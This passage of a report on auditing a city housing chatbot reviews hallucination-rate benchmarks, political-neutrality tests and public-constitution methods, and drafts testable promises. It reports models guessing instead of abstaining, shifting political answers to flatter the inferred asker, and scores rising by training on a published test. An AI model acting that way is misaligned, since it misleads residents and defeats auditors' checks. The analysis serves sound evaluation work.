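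The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures willingness to abstain with factual questions that have one correct answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. An AI grader then marks each reply. The "hallucination rate" is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

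The leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra ranked second in the share of questions answered correctly. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but a model can also answer wrongly because it learned a false fact in training, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

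The rate depends on a model's settings as well as on the model. Carbon's 11% was at high reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists it at 4% on medium. A low rate isn't enough on its own, because a system that declined every question would score zero. The third-lowest rate on the same page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

The hallucination rate is also easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of nearly 60%. Carbon answered 58% correctly and got about 5% wrong. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and on that assumption Fable is the better model. Carbon is better if a wrong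 answer does more than about three times that much harm.

The same reasoning determines when a chatbot should abstain. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. A tenant given the wrong appeal deadline could lose their home, so the office might reasonably require at least 90% for questions about deadlines and accept less for questions about opening hours. The office has to choose the threshold, and calibration data can then show whether the chatbot keeps to it.

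Unlike the models in these tests, the housing chatbot can search the city's benefit rules. Good search results could help it guess less often, but an outdated page could lead it to give a wrong answer with confidence.

### Questions without an agreed answer

To calculate the ECE or the Brier score, an auditor needs to know whether each answer was right. Jackson and colleagues therefore removed ambiguous questions from their test. The answer to "Will my appeal succeed?" is uncertain today, but the auditor can score the chatbot's estimate once the appeal is over. Questions such as "Is it fair that my benefit stops when my son moves in?" and "Should the city cap rents?" will never have a result to compare with the chatbot's answer.

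The auditor could ask a panel to vote on such questions and treat the majority view as correct, but the score would then measure how well the chatbot predicts the panel's vote. The office can still require the chatbot to mention that people disagree, and an auditor would check that as a rule about content, as with the rule on legal advice.

### The candour promise, rewritten

Tenants need words more than percentages, so the office could use a few fixed labels and test what each is worth. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes a similar approach, choosing its hedges from a meta-analysis of the numbers people attach to 35 common expressions. For March 2026, the promise might read:

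- Policy and version: policy U-1, version 1. Every answer about the benefit rules carries the label "confirmed" or "probably right, please check". If the chatbot can't answer, it replies "I don't know" and gives a caseworker's contact details. An answer without a label counts as "confirmed", because people tend to trust plain statements.
- Actions and period: replies from the public chatbot, under one fixed configuration, to questions that the auditor sends from 1 to 31 March 2026. In each of the three languages, there are 600 questions that the published rules settle and 200 that they don't, such as questions with an essential fact missing.
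- Obtainable records with named writers: the auditor's copies of the 2,400 replies, an answer key that two outside housing advisers write beforehand, the city's record of the configuration, and the auditor's survey of 100 tenants per language, who estimate how many answers in 100 with each label would be right.
- Decision rule: in each language, the city claims that at least 95% of "confirmed" answers are right, and between 60% and 90% of "probably right" ones. It also claims that the chatbot answers at least 80% of the questions the rules settle and replies "I don't know" to at least 80% of the others. Each part is supported if its 90% interval lies wholly within the stated range, and contradicted if the interval lies wholly outside. The tenants' median estimate for a label must also be no more than 10 points above the measured share, or that part is contradicted. The whole claim is supported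 only if every part is, and one contradicted part contradicts it. Any other result is undecidable.

If 400 Vietnamese answers were labeled "confirmed", 12 or fewer mistakes would support the 95% claim and 28 or more would contradict it. A confident answer to a question the rules don't settle counts as a mistake under its label. The 90% ceiling on "probably right" stops the office from protecting itself by putting a warning on nearly every answer. The minimum answer rate stops the chatbot from passing if it tells everyone "I don't know".

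The web page could read: "In our March test, at least 95 in 100 answers marked 'confirmed' were right. If an answer is marked 'probably right', check it with a caseworker before you act on it. These labels cover the benefit rules, not questions of opinion."

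## Claims of political neutrality and why the measures disagree

The promise "The assistant is politically neutral" lacks all four elements of an auditable claim. Suppose the chatbot tells a resident that economists often criticise rent caps, and a tenants' group complains that this favours landlords. The office could reply that the statement is accurate, that other answers mention tenants' arguments, or that neutrality doesn't mean pleasing everyone. If a landlords' group made the opposite complaint, the office could reply in the same way. A claim is too vague to test when nobody can name an observation that would contradict it, and the office can explain away any transcript under this one. The auditor should therefore first ask the office for an example of an answer that would break the promise.

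The office would then have to show that its test has construct validity, meaning that it measures neutrality and not something else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

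A measure can be valid for one kind of text and fail on another. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, compared AI-written text with phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other. Democrats favour "domestic violence" and "minimum wage", while Republicans favour "tax increases" and "government spending". The method works fairly well for news, where its results for 48 outlets correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. But a housing chatbot that correctly explained the rules for tenants fleeing domestic violence would appear to lean Democratic.

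### What "neutral" leaves open

A test of neutrality needs a baseline to measure any lean against. Researchers often give AI models quizzes such as the Political Compass Test, which has an economic and a social scale, but the quiz's makers chose where to put zero on each scale. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with the votes that real parties cast. Those voting records are public, but a model that falls in the middle of one country's parliament could fall at the edge of another's.

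The tester also has to decide whose disagreements count. Most tests divide people into American liberals and conservatives. But a city's dispute over rent caps may be between tenants and landlords, with liberals and conservatives in each group.

The choice of topics also affects the result. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics, comparing the passages they wrote for and against a position, and graded 14.5% of the pairs as unequal. The unequal pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, so a test without those topics would have made the same models look more neutral.

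Finally, the tester needs a rule for questions the evidence has settled. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Andrew Hall of Stanford, who recounts the episode in *AI's Political Architecture*, says Google quickly fixed it. Gemini's answer would have scored well on a test that rewarded balance on every question. But people can also disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

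### Eight approximations of neutrality

Some researchers think no choice of baseline or topics could make a system fully neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out that a moderate position is still a position, and that the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that never discusses a proposed rent cap may help those who want to keep things as they are. Neutrality is also hard to confirm, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions of the system's makers.

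Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training data and the people who rate a model's answers have political leanings. Models also choose words partly by chance, so a system that is neutral on average can still give a slanted reply.

Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth attempting. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating it as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each to a resident's question, "Should the city cap rents?"

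| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The resident learns nothing |
| Output | Avoidance | It explains what a rent cap is but doesn't answer the question | The resident may be confused, and the facts it picks can hint at a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak arguments can look as credible as strong ones |
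| Output | Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still sway people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer, whatever their politics | That answer may itself lean, and it ignores personal needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It matches the resident's own politics | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | The city publishes the chatbot's known leanings | The leanings remain and can still influence people |
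| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Residents can choose among systems with different leanings | They need to know each system's leanings, and conflicting answers may confuse them |

Some of these approximations conflict. A chatbot that gives tenants and landlords different answers to match their politics achieves reflective neutrality but not uniform neutrality. If the office promises only that its chatbot is "neutral", it can cite whichever approximation fits the transcripts. The office alone can't achieve neutrality through diversity, because that depends on what other systems are available.

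Fisher and colleagues also ran a small test of existing models, choosing the desired type of response for each question themselves. GPT-4o offered several viewpoints on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. This counts against Claude only if those rights are a settled matter, so the researchers had to take a position on that before they could score the models.

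### Equal approval from opposing sides

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, thinks neutrality can have a practical definition. He rejects two simpler ones. A system trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, and a system that gives only true facts can still mislead people by choosing which facts to include.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) instead proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer "fairly includes their perspective", and the same percentage of each side should approve. Survey respondents therefore judge whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it or would have written it that way.

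Both conditions matter. Suppose an auditor shows four answers about rent caps to supporters and opponents:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a cap | 80% | 35% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 30% | 30% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 50% | 50% |
| Explains the main arguments on each side | 66% | 64% |

The refusal and the vague answer are perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer the last answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal definition on the Pareto frontier, the answers that can't be improved for one side without making them worse for the other. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|. Only the first and last answers in the table are on the frontier. The last is the neutral one because its gap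 is 2 points, while the first answer's is 45.

They tested this definition on 20 American issues, such as abortion and gun control, with 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each prompt. Five were models' ordinary replies, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The scores below run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

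| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Of the five models, Grok's ordinary answers had the most even approval, but on 19 of the 20 issues they were off the frontier, meaning that some other answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap between the sides but was on the frontier most often. A buyer could therefore rank either model higher, depending on which half of the definition they cared about, even approval or being on the frontier. The frontier also depends on which answers the researchers included, and a better ninth answer could have removed others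 from it.

The balanced answer best matched the definition on 60% of the issues, which is encouraging because the participants disagreed about them. Still, some people objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own side.

Fairness ratings from a single group of raters can be misleading. On average, participants rated the balanced answer at most 2% less fair than an answer that argued only for their own side. Stray and colleagues conclude that all their survey questions measured much the same thing, politically motivated approval. A panel of only tenants could therefore rate a one-sided answer about rent caps as perfectly fair. The definition guards against this by requiring approval from opponents too.

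The weak point of Stray's proposal is deciding who counts as a side. He would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. He thinks a chatbot might present the case for a flat Earth to someone who believes in it, but needn't do so for everybody. He admits that this judgement is perhaps the hardest part and that people could manipulate it by making a fringe view seem popular. The 2026 study avoided the problem by choosing only issues that depend on values.

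Stray presents his definition as a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the two can differ. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used AI models to compare the two encyclopedias' neutrality, draws an eight-part definition from the same policy. That definition requires articles to present significant views "fairly and proportionally" and to avoid exaggerating fringe ones. An answer that gives a minority view only a sentence could satisfy it and still win little approval from the minority.

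### Slant as ordinary people perceive it

Other researchers ask people whether an answer favours one party. Hall argues that contested questions of value have no correct answer to measure against, and that users' trust depends on how they experience a model's political slant.

*Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation*, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall, is the main study behind this approach. The researchers put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, for 180,126 assessments. The raters, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. This agreement across parties is the best evidence that the perceived slant reflects more than the raters' own politics, because partisans who just disliked hearing the other side would have reported opposite slants.

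People also seem to want less slant. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they judged unslanted. In the main study, instructing the models to be neutral made their answers more ambivalent, and people perceived those answers as more neutral. This is an easy fix for a deployer, but an ambivalent answer is an improvement only if the question calls for one.

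Perceived slant is a poor guide when the public is wrong about a fact. If most residents believed that half of all benefit claims were fraudulent, they might see the true figure as propaganda. Westwood and colleagues don't think this explains their results, because they chose topics that depend mainly on values. They still caution that perception should be only one of several criteria.

### How companies and researchers test for bias

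The White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from federal contractors in July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that autumn. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores the replies for five kinds of bias:

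- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided account.
- Political refusals: declining a political question without a valid reason.

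Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest on charged prompts, especially liberal ones. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so the scale has no obvious pass mark.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so bias could be much more common in political responses than this figure suggests. If one response in 1,000 touched on politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

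Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing viewpoints, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on even-handedness (whether both sides got equally deep and helpful answers), opposing perspectives (whether a reply acknowledged the other side) and refusals.

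| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies acknowledging the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The models weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because Claude ran with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic also explains that it could have made almost any model fail by adding more criteria, and that it chose a level of strictness between the extremes, so the percentages depend partly on that choice.

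Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges. A model may not detect a bias it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. Anthropic partly addressed this by having GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. But both could miss the same bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that AI models often label neutral articles as left-leaning.

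GPT-5 and Claude graded replies under the same instructions but effectively applied different definitions of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and people had different views. Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4.

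Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so Stray and colleagues are unfair to it when they call the companies' tests proprietary and opaque. But publishing a test lets developers train for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs from the categories and task types in Anthropic's test, trained models on them, and measured the result with Anthropic's method. A gain could mean that a model has become fairer or that it has learned to handle this kind of request.

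More recent scores are higher. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Residents seldom ask a benefits office for either, so the higher scores may be of little use in judging a housing chatbot.

Rozado combines four measures: the comparison with congressional language, an AI model's labels for policy recommendations, the tone of text about 290 public figures, and three political quizzes. He converts each result to a z-score (its distance from the average in standard deviations) and averages the four. Most chatbots leaned left on all four measures, which is more convincing than a left lean on any one alone. The combined score is relative, though, so it would change if he tested a different set of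 models. Rozado also accepts that another mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

### Why one system gets different verdicts

Grok, Gemini and OpenAI's models have all done well on some tests and badly on others:

| Test | Grok | Gemini | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025 | Second least biased | Among the most biased | Among the most biased |
| Hall's report of the slant survey, late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning | The only major model not clearly left-leaning | Clearly left-leaning |
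| Anthropic, November 2025 | 96% even-handed | 97% even-handed | 89% even-handed |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly equal approval | Small liberal lean | Largest liberal lean |

The measures disagree partly because companies replaced their models between tests. Rozado tested Gemini 1.5, for instance, while Anthropic tested Gemini 2.5. But the slant survey and Anthropic's test were only months apart and still produced opposite results for Grok.

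Both verdicts can be right, because a model can argue equally well for each side and still favor one when a user asks what the law should be. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask a model to argue for a given side, and Grok 4 did this about equally well for both. The survey used questions that let the model choose a position, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty.

A housing chatbot that refused every political question would treat supporters and opponents of a rent cap identically, and people would probably perceive no slant. But it would fail OpenAI's measure of refusals and Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, which requires helpful answers. It would also fail maximum equal approval if both sides preferred an answer that explained the arguments.

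Suppose a resident asks the chatbot whether most people on housing benefit are cheating, and the city's audit has found fraud in 2% of claims. An answer with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" would pass a test of equal length but leave the resident badly misinformed. Accurate answers to such questions have to favor one side, so an auditor should score them against the evidence and leave them out of any test of balance.

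### Who is asking, and in which language

A model's measured politics also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on two political quizzes and a large set of survey questions, varying only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the 500 most divisive survey questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43%.

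Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers much less, partly because they already leaned far that way. The models also seemed to make assumptions about askers who didn't describe themselves. In 94% of replies to a separate question, they guessed that the person was a researcher, pollster or academic. They also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a single quiz can't measure a fixed political position, though they don't treat these predictions as proof of what happens inside a model.

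In Fisher and colleagues' terms, these models fail at uniform neutrality and come closer to reflective neutrality. Few residents will tell a benefits chatbot how they vote, but many will write "I'm a landlord" or "I'm behind on my rent". The auditor should include details like these in the test prompts.

The language of the question also affects the results. Amayuelas and colleagues tested their 11 models in 16 languages and found that language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral point as the choice of model did. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations and found that results depended heavily on the language, the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers. The housing office therefore can't make its chatbot neutral in Vietnamese just by buying a model that does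 well in English.

### The neutrality promise, rewritten

A checkable substitute needs a named definition, a list of topics, paired prompts, raters from named groups, a margin and a statement of what it leaves out. For March 2026, it might be:

- Policy and version: policy N-1, version 1. On five listed housing issues, the assistant gives no opinion of its own and explains the main arguments on each side. If the law or the city's published figures settle a question, it gives that answer without balancing it. A resident's stated politics or interests don't change the substance of the answer. The list contains the five most recent housing issues on which at least a third of the city council opposed the majority.
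- Actions and period: English replies from the public chatbot, under one fixed configuration, to requests that the auditor sends from 1 to 31 March 2026. There are 200 matched pairs, 40 for each issue, with one request from a supporter's viewpoint and one from an opponent's. Another 200 loaded questions have settled answers.
- Obtainable records with named writers: the auditor's copies of the 600 replies; an answer key that two outside housing advisers write beforehand; labels from two coders, one chosen by a tenants' union and one by a landlords' association; ratings from at least 800 supporters and 800 opponents of each proposal, who each rate one reply per issue; and the city's record of the configuration.
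- Decision rule: on each issue, the city claims that the shares of supporters and opponents who say a reply fairly represents their view differ by less than 10 points, and that both shares exceed 50%. Each part is supported if its 90% interval lies wholly within the stated range, and contradicted if the interval lies wholly outside. Up to 12 pairs that both coders call unequal support the claim, and 28 or more contradict it. Up to 4 wrong answers to the settled questions support it, and 16 or more contradict it. The whole claim is supported only if every part is, and one contradicted part contradicts it. Any other result is undecidable.
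- Not covered: Spanish and Vietnamese, other issues, long conversations, and whether the benefit rules themselves are fair.

The 50% minimum prevents the chatbot from passing with answers that both sides dislike equally. Each issue has to pass separately so that a lean towards tenants on one can't cancel out a lean towards landlords on another. The survey has to be so large because of this requirement. With ten issues and only 400 raters on each side, a perfectly balanced chatbot with 70% approval would have roughly a one in five chance of meeting the 10-point margin on all of them.

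If the results support the claim, the web page could read: "In March we tested the assistant in English on five disputed housing issues. On each one, supporters and opponents were about equally likely to say that its answers represented their view fairly." The page should list the issues and exclusions next to this statement. A city that can't afford to survey 1,600 residents could promise only that the assistant gives no opinions on housing policy, and test that the same way as the promise about legal advice.

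The rewritten claim leaves out much of what a resident might mean by "neutral". Choosing issues from council votes makes it harder for the office to pick easy ones, but it misses problems that no councillor has raised. The survey also does not account for people who reject both sides of a proposal. The largest omission is the benefit rules, which a political majority wrote. A resident who thinks those rules are unjust could think a chatbot that explains them faithfully is taking the council's side, and ratings of its answers about rent caps would not settle that complaint.

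## Claims to reflect community values: surveys, panels and stakeholder procedures

The housing office's eighth and last promise is "The assistant reflects our community's values." To test it, an auditor would first have to know which community the office means. It could be everyone in the city, the tenants who claim housing benefit, or the voters who elected the council. These groups would probably disagree about how firmly the chatbot should warn a tenant who mentions unreported income.

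The office hasn't named any values either. Even if it named "fairness", a landlord and a tenant could both accept the word but want opposite answers about rent arrears. Residents also can't tell who spoke for the community or how the office settled disagreements. Nor can they tell what the chatbot does differently as a result, since a city could hold a well-run public meeting about AI and then install the vendor's standard product unchanged.

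A stakeholder procedure can fill many of these gaps. It is a documented process for choosing affected people, consulting them and giving them influence over a system's rules. An auditor can check its records even when nobody can say exactly what a whole city values.

### Values and preferences

Research on "value alignment", which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, is less helpful here than its name suggests. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no group whose values a model should follow. It also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, typically by having a rater choose between two replies.

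People's preferences can be a poor guide to their values. A tenant might pick the shorter of two replies because it is easier to read, yet care a great deal about being told every ground for appeal. The choice alone doesn't show why the tenant made it.

These percentages are approximate. Smart and colleagues started from papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about training models on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

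Only 29 of the 94 papers reported the number of human raters, which was usually below 100. A vendor's claim that its model is "aligned with human values" could therefore be based on the choices of a few dozen people whom nobody has described.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the office asks residents whether the chatbot should warn every tenant who mentions a new job that hiding income is an offence. English speakers make up four-fifths of the respondents, and 80% of them approve. Among the Spanish and Vietnamese speakers who make up the rest, 30% approve. The overall score is:

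0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70

The office could announce that 70% of residents back the rule, although 70% of the minority did not approve it. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the sample is already representative and the figure for all residents is correct.

One alternative is to multiply the groups' approval rates instead of averaging them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used this "group-aware consensus" to select rules for a model:

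consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

The warning rule would score 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, far below the cut-off of about 0.72 in their study. If two groups approve of a rule equally, it needs about 85% approval in each to reach that cut-off. But the score falls as the number of groups rises, so a cut-off means little unless the number of groups is also fixed. With four groups at 85% approval each, the score would be only 0.52.

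The results also depend on how the researchers define the groups. Huang and colleagues used software to cluster people who voted alike. If Vietnamese speakers were spread across two such clusters, the results could again hide their rejection of a rule. The city should therefore name the groups it will report before anyone votes. Disagreement can also be lost before the counting starts, because alignment datasets often filter out examples on which raters disagree, as Bao and colleagues point out.

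Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, also shows that no counting method is free of such problems. Suppose three equally large groups rank privacy (P), speed (S) and fraud prevention (F) as P-S-F, S-F-P and F-P-S. Two-thirds prefer privacy to speed, two-thirds prefer speed to fraud prevention, and two-thirds prefer fraud prevention to privacy. Whichever value the office puts first, a majority would prefer another.

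Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites later work that used such results to argue that no single objective for an AI system can meet every reasonable demand. The city still has to pick a counting rule and should publish it before the vote.

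### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. The organizers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's statements.

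The researchers removed duplicates, unclear statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements. They then took those with the highest consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's list of principles contained 95. The cut-off was therefore 0.72 to keep the two lists comparable, not because anyone had argued that this was a fair level of agreement. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

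Researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the written principles used in training. One used principles from the public and the other used Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's refused to answer.

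The public's model was also slightly worse at matching Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined political questions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A system can therefore follow rules people chose and still give answers that resemble their opinions less than another system's answers do.

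The experiment's records are unusually good and include the anonymised votes and the code that turned them into rules. But the paper's two opinion groups contain 708 and 386 people, a total of 1,094, while it reports only 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, which is a larger gap.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus is stricter than a simple majority, but a rule could still pass even if more than a quarter of one group didn't agree with it.

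### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices, but didn't review the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

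The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and that model had already been trained on data about human preferences. It does not show that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. The average also obscures the topics where people disagreed most with the rankings, which included political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

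OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some of these, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes affected the guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted.

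In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the participants' reasons in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for good answers, including contradictory ones, while the core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version is that the answer should include relevant Islamic context, and another is that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user requests it. Neither is in the core version. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

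They also tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A crowd's average preference is easier to predict than one person's choice, so a good match with the average is weak evidence of how many people are content.

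### Who takes part, and what they can choose

The choice of participants can change how a model behaves. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery with quotas to choose 145 raters from an existing dataset, so that the panel resembled US adults in seven respects, such as age, religion and education. Models trained on this panel's preferences fitted the 2023 public constitution better than models trained on the whole pool, under all six ranking methods the researchers tried.

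Sana and colleagues didn't require panel members to live in the United States, and the panel included raters from several locations. They set quotas for one characteristic at a time. A city panel built this way could have the right share of Vietnamese speakers and the right share of tenants even if every Vietnamese speaker on it owned a home.

Participants can also express only the preferences that the options allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the replies of 21 models. The models' English replies consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, so they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four replies to a prompt in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four replies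 with diverse values raised that to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

If the housing office showed residents four polite versions of the same answer, it could find strong agreement without learning what anyone wanted. Residents should therefore help write the questions and the options. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a precedent: Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India for which civil society groups and users helped decide what to test and how to score it.

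### Fit to a text and fit to a community

Once a community has written its rules, someone has to check whether the system follows them. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have AI models do this for one another. Two models answer the same prompt without seeing the constitution, and a third reads it and judges which answer fits better. After many such comparisons, each model j receives a score:

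tⱼ = sum over all judges i of tᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is how strongly judge i favours model j's answers. Each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score tᵢ, on the assumption that a model that follows the constitution well also judges well whether others do. Chang and colleagues accept that the assumption may hold for kindness but not for plain speaking.

The method can detect deliberate changes. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of the six models tested, but 1573 after training on it. For a constitution on kindness, the models' judgments differed from people's judgments about as much as people disagreed with each other.

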